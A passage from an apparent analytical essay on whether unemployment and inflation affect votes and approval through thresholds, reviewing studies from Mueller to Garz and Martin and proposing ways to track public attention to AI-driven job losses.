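A smooth curve can also look like a kink. The S-curve from the first section has no threshold, but for rises of zero to three points it differs by at most 0.3 points of the vote from a kinked line whose slope changes from 0.7 to 2.3 at a rise of 1.5 points. No election result is precise enough to tell them apart in that range, yet they diverge for larger rises. For a rise of eight points, the kinked line gives a loss of 16 points and the S-curve gives 9.5.

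Kappe estimates that a government loses 6.4 points of approval for each point of unemployment. This slope describes responses to normal monthly changes in unemployment, which are a few tenths of a point, so it doesn't support predicting a 32-point loss from a five-point rise.

### A checklist for published thresholds

1. Identify the threshold variable exactly. A monthly change, a rise over a term and a level of unemployment are three different variables, and a threshold in one cannot stand in for a threshold in another.
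2. Find out whether the model allows a kink, a jump or both. If the equation permits only one, the study is not evidence against the other.
3. Check that the p-value accounts for the search, preferably through a bootstrap, and how many coefficients the test allows to change.
4. Look for the gap between the two slopes and its standard error. If the study leaves them out, the calculation above for Kappe gives an approximation.
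5. Count the observations inside the confidence interval for the threshold. If they make up a large part of the sample, the threshold cannot sort cases reliably.
6. Count the separate episodes beyond the threshold, not the months or counties, and see whether the estimate survives without the largest one.
7. Compare the threshold model with a smooth curve as well as with a straight line. Hansen did something similar when predicting GDP growth from housing starts. The error on left-out data was 10.4 for a straight line, 9.9 for the best smooth curve and 9.97 for a smooth curve with one join, so the shape made little difference.
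8. Compare the largest value in the data with the value in the forecast. Beyond that point, the forecaster should use several shapes and widen the range of outcomes accordingly.
9. Test the model on data that played no part in the search. The researcher hides some observations, repeats the entire search on the rest, and predicts the hidden ones with both the threshold model and the straight line. Keeping the threshold from the full sample would be cheating, because the hidden observations helped to choose it. In the invented example, hiding the sixth election leaves the best threshold at two. The kink then predicts a loss of 10.6 points and the straight line 8.9. The actual loss was 10, so the squared error is 0.3 for the kink and 1.2 for the line. One hidden election is a single trial, and a real test would repeat this for each election or recession in turn. If the straight line has the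 smaller average error, a forecaster should use the line, even if the threshold has a p-value of 0.03.

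## Unemployment and the vote

Berlemann and Enkelmann (2014), in *The Economic Determinants of U.S. Presidential Approval*, reviewed four decades of American studies. About half found that unemployment affects a president's approval. The results depended heavily on the years studied. A threshold could produce this pattern. If the public mostly ignores unemployment while it is low and reacts strongly when it is high, a study of the late 1960s will find no effect and a study of the early 1980s will find a large one.

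Some researchers put the threshold at zero change in unemployment, which is the grievance asymmetry, and others put it at a high level of unemployment. If the threshold is zero change, the incumbent loses votes at the higher rate from the first tenth of a point of increase. If it is 7 percent unemployment, the rise to 6.1 percent in Hall's forecast would have little effect on the vote.

### The kink at zero

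Mueller's 1970 model covered about 300 polls taken between 1945 and January 1969. His economic variable, the "slump," was the unemployment rate at the time of the poll minus the rate at the start of the president's term, or zero if that difference was negative. If a president takes office with unemployment at 6 percent, the model predicts lower approval only when unemployment rises above 6 percent. A fall to 4 percent does not raise predicted approval, and a return to 6 percent does not lower it.

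Mueller chose this kink to make the data "come out right", as Berlemann, Enkelmann and Kuhlenkasper (2013) point out in *Unraveling the Relationship between Presidential Approval and the Economy*. Because this was an informal search, an ordinary significance test is too lenient. *Economic Prosperity and Presidential Popularity* reports that Hibbs attacked the result in 1974, and it describes unemployment as a predictor of limited value.

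In 1975 Howard Bloom and Douglas Price reported a similar asymmetry in congressional elections. Later researchers disagreed about it, according to Maloney and Pickering's *Voting and the Economic Cycle* (2014). Roderick Kiewiet in 1983 and Michael Lewis-Beck in 1988 rejected the asymmetry using international data. Alexander Pacek and Benjamin Radcliff found it in emerging economies in 1995, and Peter Nannestad and Martin Paldam found it in Denmark in 1997.

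In surveys of individual Danes from 1986 to 1992, Nannestad and Paldam found that opinions of the economy predicted support for the governing parties better among people who thought the economy was getting worse than among people who thought it was improving. Erikson's objection applies here, because Danes who already disliked the government may have called the economy bad for that reason. The study also covers opinions of the economy, so it gives no unemployment figure that a forecaster could watch.

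Dassonneville and Lewis-Beck (2014), in *Macroeconomics, Economic Crisis and Electoral Outcomes*, tested the asymmetry on 359 elections in 31 European countries, starting in 1950. They related the governing parties' combined vote share to growth in gross domestic product (GDP) in the year before the election year, controlling for the same parties' share at the previous election and for lasting differences between countries. In a linear model, each percentage point of growth is associated with 0.74 more points of the vote. When they let the slope change at zero growth, it was 1.00 below zero (standard error 0.39) and 0.66 above it (standard error 0.15).

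Dassonneville and Lewis-Beck conclude that growth matters almost twice as much in a recession. But the gap between the slopes is only 0.34, and they do not report its standard error. If the two estimates are independent, it is

√(0.387² + 0.146²) ≈ 0.41,

so the 95 percent interval for the gap runs from about −0.5 to 1.2. The estimates may not be independent, but that cannot rescue the result. The smallest standard error that any correlation between them allows is 0.387 − 0.146, or 0.24, and the gap would still be only 1.4 standard errors. Significance at the 5 percent level takes 1.96. A second version of the model, which treats the differences between countries as random, gives a wider gap of 0.59, or about 1.5 standard errors if the estimates are independent. The kink barely improves the fit either. R-squared is 0.809 with the straight line and 0.810 with the kink.

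Deep recessions are also rare in these data. The worst contraction before any of the 359 elections was 12.8 percent, and the study's summary figures imply that it accounts for about a quarter of the variation in negative growth.

Dassonneville and Lewis-Beck placed the kink at zero because it seemed the natural point, and did not search for a better one. When they replaced the coalition's vote with that of the prime minister's party alone, the effect of growth fell to 0.39 points and the asymmetry disappeared. They attribute this to the very uneven size of prime ministers' parties across Europe. But Duch and Stevenson, among others, had argued that voters hold the prime minister's party more responsible than its partners, so the asymmetry should have been easiest to find there. Dassonneville and Lewis-Beck also ran a version with unemployment in place of growth, which covers only the 181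 elections since 1980. They report a similar asymmetry with weaker significance, but publish no coefficients.

The financial crisis is a partial test of whether a large shock changes how voters respond. Dassonneville and Lewis-Beck estimated a separate loss for the 41 elections from 2008 onwards and could not distinguish it from zero. In one version of the model, the slope on growth was about twice as steep in those years, but in the other it was not clearly different.

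Maloney and Pickering explain a kink at zero without assuming that anyone feels losses more than gains. They split GDP into a long-run trend and a cycle around it, and voters into two kinds. Naive voters look only at current output, so they reward a boom, while sophisticated voters recognize the boom as unsustainable and punish the government for the instability. The two groups' votes roughly cancel out in a boom, but both groups vote against the government in a slump.

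Maloney and Pickering's data, from over 400 general elections in 75 countries between 1975 and 2002, fit this account. The incumbent loses 3.56 percent of the vote in a downswing of one standard deviation. An upswing of the same size brings no gain, and the estimated effect is a loss of 0.71 percent that they cannot distinguish from zero. The pattern is the same whether trend growth is fast or slow, but if voters simply disliked bad times, they should react more strongly to a downswing when trend growth is slow. Forecasters can't easily use the result, because the trend is a smoothed average that draws on later years, so nobody knows how far the economy is below it until some time after the election.

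Park (2019), in *Punishing without rewards?*, looked for the asymmetry in surveys from 122 elections in 42 democracies between 1996 and 2016, using both official indicators and voters' own perceptions. It appeared among some groups of voters with some indicators, but not consistently. Park judges that it is "still safe to assume a linear relationship". That seems right for a kink at zero, given how weak the European gap turns out to be. Park's test is less informative about a kink at a high level of unemployment, because a comparison of good times with bad times puts a rise from 4 to 5 percent in the same group as a rise from 9 to 10.

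### A bend near 7 percent

Yantek's *Polity and economy under extreme economic conditions* compared monthly approval of Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher. The only economic effect it found was a negative American reaction to "crisis-level" unemployment. Two later studies gave a figure for that level.

Berlemann and colleagues fitted a curve without choosing its shape in advance. They built it from many short, smooth pieces and added a penalty for bending, with the size of the penalty determined by the data. A larger penalty brings the curve closer to a straight line. They used 603 months of Gallup approval ratings from 1953 to 2006 and controlled for inflation, government spending, time in office, war casualties, 120 political events and differences between presidents.

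Approval falls slowly at first as unemployment rises, then faster. When unemployment rises from 4 to 7 percent, a president loses about 3 points of approval, or about 1 for each point of unemployment. When it rises from 7 to 10 percent, the loss is about 14 points, or nearly 5 for each point of unemployment. This would explain why earlier studies disagree. Approval in these data has a standard deviation of 12 points, so a study of a period with low unemployment could easily miss a 1-point effect.

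Berlemann and colleagues put the threshold at about 4 percent in their introduction and about 7 percent in their results. The steep part of their curve also depends on few episodes. Unemployment was above 7 percent in 118 of the 603 months, mainly under Ford, Carter, Reagan and the elder Bush. It rose above 9 percent only in the 1981–82 recession, so the curve above that level mostly describes Reagan's first term. Yantek's finding comes from the same years, so it cannot confirm that part of the curve.

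The curve also assumes that the effect of unemployment does not depend on the rest of the economy. Berlemann and colleagues fitted a second model in which unemployment, inflation and government spending could modify each other's effects. It scored −1,650 on the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that penalizes complexity, against −1,494 for the first model (lower is better). In the second model, the effect of high unemployment on approval varies with inflation and spending, so there may be no single unemployment rate at which approval starts to fall quickly.

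*Presidential approval and macroeconomic conditions* (Choi, James and colleagues, 2016) applies threshold regression to quarterly data from 1960 to mid-2012 and estimates a threshold in the unemployment rate slightly above 7 percent. Above it, falling unemployment clearly raises approval, and below it the effect almost vanishes. The data include the years after the 2008 financial crisis, when unemployment reached 10 percent, so the estimate rests on more than Reagan's recession. But it doesn't independently confirm the findings of Berlemann and colleagues, whose sample includes 47 of the same 52 years. Unlike Berlemann and colleagues, Choi and colleagues find no association between inflation and approval.

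Choi and colleagues' result doesn't fit a simple grievance asymmetry, because good news helps the president when unemployment is high, whereas in Kappe's British data falls in unemployment barely helped governments. In the 1984 presidential election, for example, U.S. unemployment was still above 7 percent, but it had fallen from nearly 11, and Reagan won 49 states. Unemployment was also above 7 percent at four other presidential elections since 1948. The incumbent's party lost in 1976, 1980 and 1992 and won in 2012. Five elections are too few to show a threshold in votes, and neither study tested for one.

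If the curve of Berlemann and colleagues still holds, the rise in unemployment that Hall forecasts, from 4.1 to 6.1 percent, would lower the president's approval by about 2 points. Another two points of unemployment would lower it by about 6 more. Approval points do not convert one for one into votes. Fair's 1978 estimate for the vote itself is linear, with a loss of 2.3 points for each point of unemployment, more than twice the rate that Hall used.

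### Round numbers in the news

Garz and Martin (2020), in *Media Influence on Vote Choices*, found evidence of jumps at whole-number unemployment rates. If unemployment rises in a month from 5.6 to 5.9 percent in one state and from 5.7 to 6.0 percent in another, their economies are almost identical, but only the second state has reached a new whole number. Garz and Martin call this a bad milestone, provided the rate has not crossed the same number in the previous six months. A good milestone is a fall to or below a whole number under the same rule. They apply similar rules to the number of unemployed people, where a milestone might be 700,000.

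They first checked whether milestones affect news coverage. They counted newspaper stories about unemployment in all 50 states over 211 months, and compared months with similar unemployment rates and similar monthly changes. A milestone raised coverage by about 9.5 percent. The effect was about eight times larger in months with an election for governor, when a milestone added roughly half a story a day to the usual 0.8.

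They then analyzed 342 elections for governor between 1994 and 2018, in 195 of which the sitting governor ran again. If the last unemployment release before the vote contained a bad milestone, the governor's share of the vote was 10.2 to 11.3 points lower, depending on the version of the model. A good milestone added 3.7 to 5.7 points, but only the largest estimate was even marginally significant. In a two-candidate race, losing 11 points of vote share moves the margin by 22.

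Several checks by Garz and Martin support a real effect. Milestones in the months after an election, which cannot have influenced it, had no significant relation to the result. When they randomly reshuffled the milestones 1,000 times, an effect as large as the real one appeared in only about 1 to 2 percent of the trials. In polls, approval of governors fell by 8.3 to 9.5 points after a bad milestone in an election month, but did not react in other months.

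The size of the effect is still hard to believe. At Hall's one-for-one rate, unemployment would have to rise by 11 points to do as much damage as a tenth of a point does here. Sitting governors in the sample won 57 percent of the vote on average, so a single statistical release would be enough to make a typical winner lose. Bad milestones were also rare, preceding only 11 of the 342 elections (3.2 percent). In the sample of governors who stood again, all of them occurred under Republicans.

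The evidence that bad milestones hurt more than good ones help is weaker still. In the version with the most detailed controls for the unemployment rate, bad milestones took away 11.3 points and good ones added 5.7. The difference, 5.6 points, is about one standard error if the estimates are independent, and Garz and Martin acknowledge that they cannot reject equal effects. The appendix to *Media Influence on Vote Choices* includes results in which the two effects are similar. Among Republican governors, good milestones added 8.8 to 11.7 points and bad ones took away 10.0 to 11.1. When Garz and Martin counted only votes for the two main parties, good milestones added 8.3 points in one version and bad ones took away 7.9. In the main results, neither kind of milestone had a significant effect on the vote for the governor's party, whether or not the governor was standing.

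Garz and Martin believe the effect comes through the news, because most people's guesses about their state's unemployment rate are off by more than 5 percentage points. People that badly informed would not notice a change from 5.9% to 6.0% on their own.

Kayser and Peress (2026), in *Do Voters Respond to the Economy or to News Reporting*, reached a different conclusion, that unemployment affects elections directly. In a mediation analysis of three million news articles in six languages from 15 developed countries, they estimated how much the economy changes the tone of the news, and how much the tone changes the vote when the economy stays the same. Multiplying the two gives the part of the economy's effect that passes through the news, which for growth is about 30 percent of the total. Peress (2017), in *Does Newspaper Coverage Mediate the Economic Vote?*, had already reported a direct effect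 of unemployment from an earlier set of two million articles.

Both findings could be true, because Kayser and Peress measure the tone of the news, while a milestone changes the amount of coverage. "Direct" also covers every route other than tone, including layoffs that people see among friends and neighbors, as in Ansolabehere, Meredith and Snowberg's account. But the mediation study has far more evidence on ordinary changes in unemployment than 11 elections can provide. A forecaster should therefore follow the unemployment rate itself and treat a whole-number milestone as a small extra risk, only when it appears in the last release before the vote. Milestones in the two releases before that made no difference in governors' elections.

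### The party that voters trust on jobs

All of these studies measure how unemployment affects the incumbent's vote, but unemployment can also affect support for a particular party. Political scientists call this issue ownership. Voters trust one party more than the other on a given problem and turn to that party when the problem gets worse. In the United States, voters trust the Democrats more on unemployment. Garz and Martin cite a 2012 study by John Wright, which showed that Democratic candidates usually do better where unemployment is high.

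Park and Reeves (2020), in *Local Unemployment and Voting for President*, tested issue ownership and punishment of the incumbent together. They linked survey respondents in 2008, 2012 and 2016 to the unemployment rate in their counties. Rising local unemployment directly increased support for the Democratic candidate. It also made people think worse of the national economy, which reduced support for the incumbent party, whichever party that was.

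The two effects can cancel out. Suppose each additional percentage point of local unemployment gives the Democrats 0.5 points of the vote through issue ownership and takes 0.5 points from the incumbent party through voters' views of the economy. The total effect is then zero under a Democratic president, while under a Republican president the incumbent party loses a full point. A researcher who pools elections under both parties will find a loss of half a point, which is not the effect under either party. Park and Reeves think this explains why so many studies find no total effect of local unemployment.

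Punishment of incumbents can prevail in state elections. Garz and Martin cite Kevin Leyden and Stephen Borrelli's estimate that a sitting governor loses 6 points of the vote when the state unemployment rate doubles, and Gary Jacobson's that each extra point of unemployment lowers a governor's approval by 5.1 points. Issue ownership may also explain part of the 11-point loss after a bad milestone. Every bad milestone in the sample of sitting governors came under a Republican, so voters may have been responding partly to their trust in Democrats on jobs rather than to a round number.

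In the 2028 presidential election, issue ownership and punishment would both move votes toward the Democrats as unemployment rises, because the incumbent party is Republican. A slope estimated mostly under Democratic presidents would be too small for that election. If a Democrat wins in 2028, the forecaster would need a smaller slope for the next term, and possibly one of the opposite sign in some places.

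### Polarization

Unemployment has risen by two points or more in three terms since 1948, and the election results are consistent with Hall's warning that polarization has weakened economic voting. The vote shares below are the incumbent party's share of the two-party vote.

| Election | Rise in unemployment (points) | Share at previous election | Share at this election | Loss per point of unemployment |
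|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 2.5 | 61.8% | 48.9% | 5.2 |
| 1992 | 2.1 | 53.9% | 46.5% | 3.5 |
| 2020 | 2.0 | 48.9% | 47.7% | 0.6 |

Three elections can't establish a trend, and the loss in 1976 looks especially large because it followed Richard Nixon's 1972 landslide, which almost any successor would have failed to match. But the next term fits the same pattern. Unemployment fell by about 2.5 points under Joe Biden, and the Democrats' vote share still fell by about 3 points. The usual explanation is inflation.

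Presidential approval in 2020 is a harder test for the bend near 7 percent. Unemployment rose from 3.5 percent in February to nearly 15 percent in April. According to the curve of Berlemann and colleagues, a rise in unemployment from 4 to 10 percent should by itself lower a president's approval by about 17 points. Trump's approval in Gallup's polls stayed between 43 and 49 percent until mid-May and fell to 39 percent only in early June, amid protests over the police killing of George Floyd. The case shows that very high unemployment is not enough to cause such a loss, but it does not cleanly refute the curve, since the public often supports its leaders in an emergency and Congress sent households large payments that replaced lost wages.

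Polarization could weaken the response without moving the threshold. Maloney and Pickering cite work by the political scientist John Zaller, who found that floating voters follow the economy while well-informed partisans hardly react to it. Suppose 20 percent of voters float, and each point of unemployment above 7 percent turns a tenth of them against the incumbent, who therefore loses 2 points of the vote. If polarization halves the number of floating voters, the loss falls to 1 point per point of unemployment, but the threshold stays at 7 percent. A forecaster who uses a threshold from an older study should therefore not assume that its slopes still hold. The data of Berlemann and colleagues end in 2006 and those of Choi and colleagues in 2012, so neither study covers the polarized politics of the Trump years.

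### Which thresholds a forecaster could use

Researchers chose most of the thresholds below in advance. The exception is the bend near 7 percent, which two teams estimated from overlapping data on approval. A forecaster can use that bend as one scenario for approval, alongside a straight line, but no one has tested an equivalent for votes, let alone for protest or legislation.

| Study | Threshold | Type | Origin | Use to a forecaster |
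|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mueller | No rise in unemployment since the term began | Kink | Choice that fitted the data | Little: the variable is convenient, but Hibbs disputed the effect |
| Bloom and Price | No change in economic conditions | Kink | Assumption | Little: later studies disagree |
| Nannestad and Paldam | Voters see no change in the economy | Kink | Assumption | None without a new survey |
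| Dassonneville and Lewis-Beck | Zero GDP growth | Kink | Assumption | Use the straight line, 0.74 points of the vote per point of growth |
| Maloney and Pickering | GDP at its long-run trend | Kink | Assumption | None in real time, because the trend needs later data |
| Park | None | Straight line | Test of asymmetry | Good default near ordinary conditions |
| Berlemann and colleagues | About 7 percent unemployment | Smooth bend, close to a kink | Estimate | Scenario for approval, with smaller slopes today |
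| Choi and colleagues | Slightly above 7 percent unemployment | Kink | Estimate | Scenario for approval, not independent of the previous row |
| Garz and Martin | Each whole number in a state's unemployment rate | Jump | Assumption, then a test | Small adjustment for governors, only at the last release before the vote |
| Kayser and Peress | None | No shape tested | Mediation analysis | Reason to follow unemployment itself and not its coverage |
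| Park and Reeves | None | No shape tested | Mediation analysis | Use different slopes for Democratic and Republican incumbents |

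## Inflation, attention and the vote

The evidence for a bend in presidential approval near 7 percent unemployment comes from two studies of largely the same years, but economists have found a threshold for inflation in several separate datasets. This is an attention threshold, the level above which the public follows an indicator much more closely. In the United States, it is about 4 percent inflation.

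### Measuring attention from surprises

*The Inflation Attention Threshold and Inflation Surges* (Pfäuti 2024) measures attention as the fraction of an inflation surprise that people build into their expectations. If people expect 2 percent inflation and it turns out to be 5, someone paying full attention would raise their estimate by three points, while someone paying none would not change it.

Let π be inflation over the past quarter, F what people had expected it to be, and F′ what they now expect for the next quarter. The equation is

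F′ = β₀ + β₁F + β₂(π − F).

People who believe that inflation lasts will give current inflation more weight in their forecasts, however closely they follow the figures. β₁ captures that belief, so Pfäuti measures attention as β₂ / β₁. All three coefficients can change when the previous month's inflation rate passes a threshold, which Pfäuti estimates by threshold regression. The method does not require attention to be higher above the threshold.

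The main data are monthly averages from the University of Michigan's Survey of Consumers, from 1978 to May 2024. The best-fitting threshold is an inflation rate of 3.91 percent. Attention is 0.18 below it and 0.35 above it, so a three-point surprise moves people's estimate of inflation by about half a point when inflation is low and by a full point when it is high. Attention jumps at the threshold, and Pfäuti found no sign that it keeps rising with inflation above it. One threshold also fit better than two or three under a criterion that penalizes extra coefficients.

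Pfäuti repeated the search on other data. The last column of the table shows the gap between the two attention levels, divided by its standard error and then squared.

| Expectations | Threshold | Attention below | Attention above | Squared ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household average, monthly from 1978 | 3.91% | 0.18 | 0.35 | 13.8 |
| Household median, monthly from 1978 | 4.44% | 0.13 | 0.21 | 6.1 |
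| Household average, quarterly from 1960 | 3.21% | 0.14 | 0.38 | 8.4 |
| Professional forecasters, quarterly from 1981 | 3.92% | 0.07 | 0.17 | 7.0 |

Pfäuti's p-values match those of an ordinary test, which doesn't account for the search for a threshold. Andrews's correction for a search requires a squared ratio of 8.68, and only the first row reaches it. That standard is a little too strict, because the search picks the threshold that best fits the whole equation, not the one with the widest gap in attention. But the first row's standard errors are probably too small, because it uses monthly observations of three-month price changes, which overlap.

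A different model, which sorts the months into two states without using the inflation rate, gives better support. It yields attention levels of 0.19 and 0.33, almost the same as those from the threshold regression, so the doubling looks fairly secure. The threshold's location is less exact, somewhere between 3 and 4.5 percent inflation.

### Other ways to measure attention

*Inflation Thresholds and Inattention*, by researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, uses the Michigan survey to measure attention to inflation. When respondents say that prices will go on rising at the current rate, the interviewer asks what that rate is. Those who answer "don't know" show that they have not been following inflation. The paper tests cut-offs of 2, 3 and 4 percent and reports that such answers are much less common once inflation passes a point between 2 and 4 percent. It can't locate that point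 more precisely because the cut-offs were fixed in advance.

Bracha and Tang (2022), in *Inflation Levels and (In)Attention*, followed the same answers from 1982 to 2021. The share of "don't know" was nearly twice as high after 2007, when inflation averaged 1.9 percent, as before 1993, when it averaged 4.1. They explain this with a model in which following inflation costs effort and only pays when a person is uncertain enough about it:

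attention = max(0, 1 − c/σ²).

Here σ² is the person's uncertainty about inflation and c is the cost of following it relative to the benefit. Someone with c = 1 ignores inflation while σ² is below 1, and takes in half of any surprise when σ² is 2. Bracha and Tang expect c to differ between people, since a household that spends its whole income on necessities gains more from knowing prices than a rich one. Thresholds then differ too, so attention across the population can rise gradually, just as Kramer's all-or-nothing voters can add up to a smooth curve. Pfäuti compared the jump only with attention that changes linearly with inflation or its volatility, so a steep S-curve might fit just as well.

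Counts of words and searches suggest a kink instead of a jump. Hubert, in a post for the Banque de France, compared French inflation from 2011 to 2022 with the monthly number of tweets and press articles about it. Both hardly moved until inflation reached about 2.5 percent, then climbed steeply with each further point. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands show a similar pattern, though the climb is much gentler in Italy and the Netherlands. *Inflation and attention thresholds* (Korenok, Munro and Chen, 2022) uses Google searches or Twitter mentions for 37 countries and finds thresholds in most of them, including one of 3.55 percent for American searches. Pfäuti suggests that this estimate is lower because people start to look up inflation before they change their expectations. These sources cover fewer years than the Michigan survey, and Hubert's contain only one large surge.

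The threshold also depends on what people are used to. Hubert reports that Korenok and colleagues found thresholds between 2 and 4 percent where inflation had been low for decades, and higher ones or none where it had been high. In *The Double-Digit Trigger*, Homeniuk (2025) counted the word "inflation" in Ukrainian parliamentary speeches and put the threshold above 10 percent. Pfäuti notes that if inflation were high but perfectly steady, people could predict it without following it. A forecaster looking for a similar threshold in unemployment should therefore expect it to differ between countries, and expect a weaker response to a slow, steady rise than to a sudden one.

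### From attention to votes

Even if attention doubles at 4 percent inflation, the effect on votes could be too small to see, because other events move elections by several points. Suppose the incumbent loses half a point of the vote for each point by which people raise their estimate of inflation. A three-point surprise would then reduce the incumbent's vote by about 0.3 points when attention is low (0.5 × 3 × 0.18) and about 0.5 points when it is high (0.5 × 3 × 0.35).

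*Inflation Surprises and Election Outcomes* (Federle, Mohr and Schularick, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on inflation surprises and votes, drawn from 365 elections in 18 advanced economies between 1948 and 2023. The researchers measure surprise as actual inflation minus the forecast made a year earlier, summed over the term excluding the election year. They control for inflation itself, so the estimates show the additional effect of a rise being unexpected.

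Each percentage point of surprise inflation adds 0.174 points to the combined vote share of extremist and populist parties, with a standard error of 0.066. A ten-point surprise adds 1.7 points, which increases those parties' vote by about 15 percent, roughly as much as a financial crisis does. But a single oil shock can cause surprise inflation in many countries in the same year. When Federle and colleagues allow for that, the standard error grows to 0.103 and the 95 percent interval includes zero.

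They argue that falling purchasing power drives the effect. Where real wages grew more slowly than usual for the country, a point of surprise inflation added 0.281 points. Elsewhere it added 0.127, which is not significant. As with Kappe's two slopes, the relevant test is whether the estimates differ from each other. The gap is 0.154, with a standard error of about 0.15 if the estimates are independent, so the votes alone do not establish a difference. The evidence on protest is stronger. A point of surprise inflation was associated with about 8 percent more demonstrations when wages lagged and slightly fewer when they did not, and that difference is significant at the 5 percent level.

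The estimated effect on incumbents is close to zero. A ten-point inflation surprise raises by about 1 percentage point the chance that the opposition gains votes, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 20 points either way. All of these equations are linear, so they provide no evidence for or against a threshold in votes.

Such effects are also hard to check against election results. In the Kiel Institute's *Inflation shocks strengthen extremist and populist parties in elections* (2024), Federle estimated before Germany's 2025 election that surprises in inflation and growth had probably added 2 points to the radical parties' support. The far-right AfD alone then gained about 10 points. This gain neither confirms nor refutes the estimate, because nobody can observe what the party would have won without the surprises.

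Presidential approval doesn't show a clear inflation threshold either. Choi and colleagues found no link between inflation and approval, although inflation was above 4 percent in nearly twenty of the years they studied, when people should have been paying close attention to it.

### The incumbents of 2024

In 2024 governing parties lost ground in many rich democracies. Britain's Conservatives fell from 44 percent of the vote to 24, and the Democrats lost the White House. Inflation is the usual explanation, although it was already well below 4 percent in both countries when they voted. The last annual rate published before the election was 2.0 percent in Britain and 2.4 percent in the United States.

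Federle and colleagues cite a survey from the campaign in which 41 percent of Americans called inflation a key problem. Prices had stopped rising quickly but had not come back down, and people still resented them. A forecaster who watched only the current inflation rate would have missed this and concluded that the danger was over. Pfäuti's threshold describes how fast people learn about inflation, but it doesn't measure how long their resentment lasts. For votes, the total rise in prices over the whole term may matter more than the latest inflation rate.

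Falling pay may affect votes more than inflation does. In *Do Voters Punish Inflation or Pay Cuts?*, Riaño and Trebbi (2026) compared American counties within the same state between 2021 and 2024. Falling real wages predicted Republican gains better than higher inflation did, although inflation was still somewhat associated with the presidential vote. The comparison can't identify a national threshold, because every county went through the same national surge in inflation. It does suggest that voters react to losses in their own area, and AI job losses would cause many such losses.

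### Tracking attention to AI job losses

The method behind the 4 percent figure also applies to a forecast about jobs, though the figure itself does not. An experiment by Roth, Settele and Wohlfart (2022) suggests that people treat news about jobs much as they treat news about inflation. Americans who learned that a recession would put their own job at greater risk became more interested in seeing an expert's recession forecast.

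A forecaster could track attention to AI job losses in three ways:

- News: the share of newspaper articles that mention AI together with terms such as "layoffs" or "job losses". *Monitoring attention to inflation in the news* (2025) describes an index of this type for France, Germany, Italy and Spain. A share is better than a count because the number of articles changes over time. Someone also has to read a sample of the matches, since "AI" and "jobs" often appear together in articles about hiring.
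- Searches: Google's figures for phrases such as "AI layoffs". Google sets the busiest month to 100 and scales the others to it, so a new peak changes every earlier value. A cut-off such as "above 50" is therefore meaningless unless the forecaster saves the series and fixes the reference month.
- Polls: Gallup's "most important problem" question measures salience directly, but it groups AI with other technology. Link, Peichl and colleagues (2025), in *Attention to the Macroeconomy*, asked German households and firms open questions to learn which economic topics were on their minds. An American version could code answers that connect AI with unemployment.

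Journalists and the public may not start paying attention to an issue at the same time. *Inflation, Attention and Expectations* measures their attention separately, using *Wall Street Journal* headlines for professionals and Google searches for everyone else. A forecaster should do the same, because a newspaper can run stories about AI layoffs for months before many readers care.

The test for a threshold would then work as follows. Let A be the news share in a given month and x the rise in the three-month average unemployment rate above the 4.1 percent base, as published by the previous month. The equation is

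A = a + bx + c · max(0, x − T) + dA₋₁ + e,

where A₋₁ is the previous month's share, which allows for stories that run on. The forecaster searches for T, checks c with the bootstrap, and repeats the search with a jump in place of the kink. The threshold also has to predict hidden months better than a straight line and a smooth curve do. Finally, the forecaster runs the same equation on AI articles that have nothing to do with jobs, such as those about data centers. If their share bends at the same T, a general wave of interest in AI is the likelier cause.

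Nobody can run this test on national data yet, because unemployment in November 2026 was still below the base and there are no months with a large rise to compare. State data may allow it sooner, because unemployment can rise in one state while it falls in another, and Google publishes search data by state. Past recessions can show whether attention to unemployment in general has a threshold, but they can't show whether the public would connect a new rise with AI.

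A threshold would still show up in attention long before it showed up in votes. Suppose passing a threshold abruptly lowers the incumbent's vote by 4 points, and other events move the vote with a standard deviation of 3. With n elections on each side of the threshold, the standard error of the difference is 3 × √(2/n). For an even chance of meeting Andrews's standard, the 4 points must be about 2.95 standard errors, which takes ten elections on each side, or 80 years of presidential elections in all. Now suppose the share of articles about AI job losses jumps from 2 to 4 percent at the threshold and varies from month to month with a standard deviation of 1 point. Five months on each side would be enough if the months were independent. If each month's share has a correlation of 0.5 with the last, it would take about 13 months on each side.

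Those 13 months would probably all belong to one episode, so an election campaign or a single famous layoff could produce the same result. A threshold found this way should be provisional in a forecast until data from a second country or a second surge confirm it.

The attention threshold could still give useful warning. Pfäuti estimates that American inflation passed it in April 2021. President Biden signed the Inflation Reduction Act 16 months later, in August 2022, and the Democrats lost the presidency more than two years after that. One case can't establish a typical delay, and much of the act concerned energy and health care. But a forecaster who had known the threshold in 2021 could have raised their estimate of the odds of a political response more than a year before the law passed.

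## Import competition, industrial robots and local votes

Economists can make up for the small number of national elections by comparing places, as Riaño and Trebbi did with counties. They have applied this method to two shocks that resemble AI job losses more than a recession does, because each destroyed particular kinds of work in particular places. One is the China shock, the surge of Chinese exports that began in the 1990s and sped up after China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001. The other is the spread of industrial robots.

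### Measuring a local shock

Factories close for many reasons, so nobody can simply count the jobs that a town lost to Chinese imports. Economists instead work out how hard the imports should have hit the town, given what it made beforehand. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Importing Political Polarization*, measure the shock to area j as

S_j = Σ_k (L_jk / L_j) × (ΔM_k / A_k).

An area is a commuting zone, a group of neighboring counties that form one local labor market. L_jk / L_j is the share of the area's workers employed in industry k in 2000, and these shares are the area's exposure. ΔM_k is the growth in American imports from China in that industry, and A_k is the size of the American market for its products in 1991. Earlier work by Autor, Dorn and Hanson divided the growth in imports by the number of American workers in the industry instead of the size of the market.

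Take an invented area with 18 percent of its workers in manufacturing.

| Industry | Share of local jobs | Growth in Chinese imports, as a share of the US market | Contribution to the shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 5% | 12 points | 0.60 |
| Electronics | 3% | 10 points | 0.30 |
| Food processing | 10% | 0.5 points | 0.05 |
| Everything else | 82% | 0 | 0 |

The area's shock is 0.95 points, a little above the average of 0.71 for 2002 to 2010. An area with the same 18 percent of its workers in manufacturing, but all of them in food processing, would have a shock of only 0.09. Autor and colleagues control for manufacturing's share of local jobs, so their estimates come from comparing areas like these two rather than factory towns with cities.

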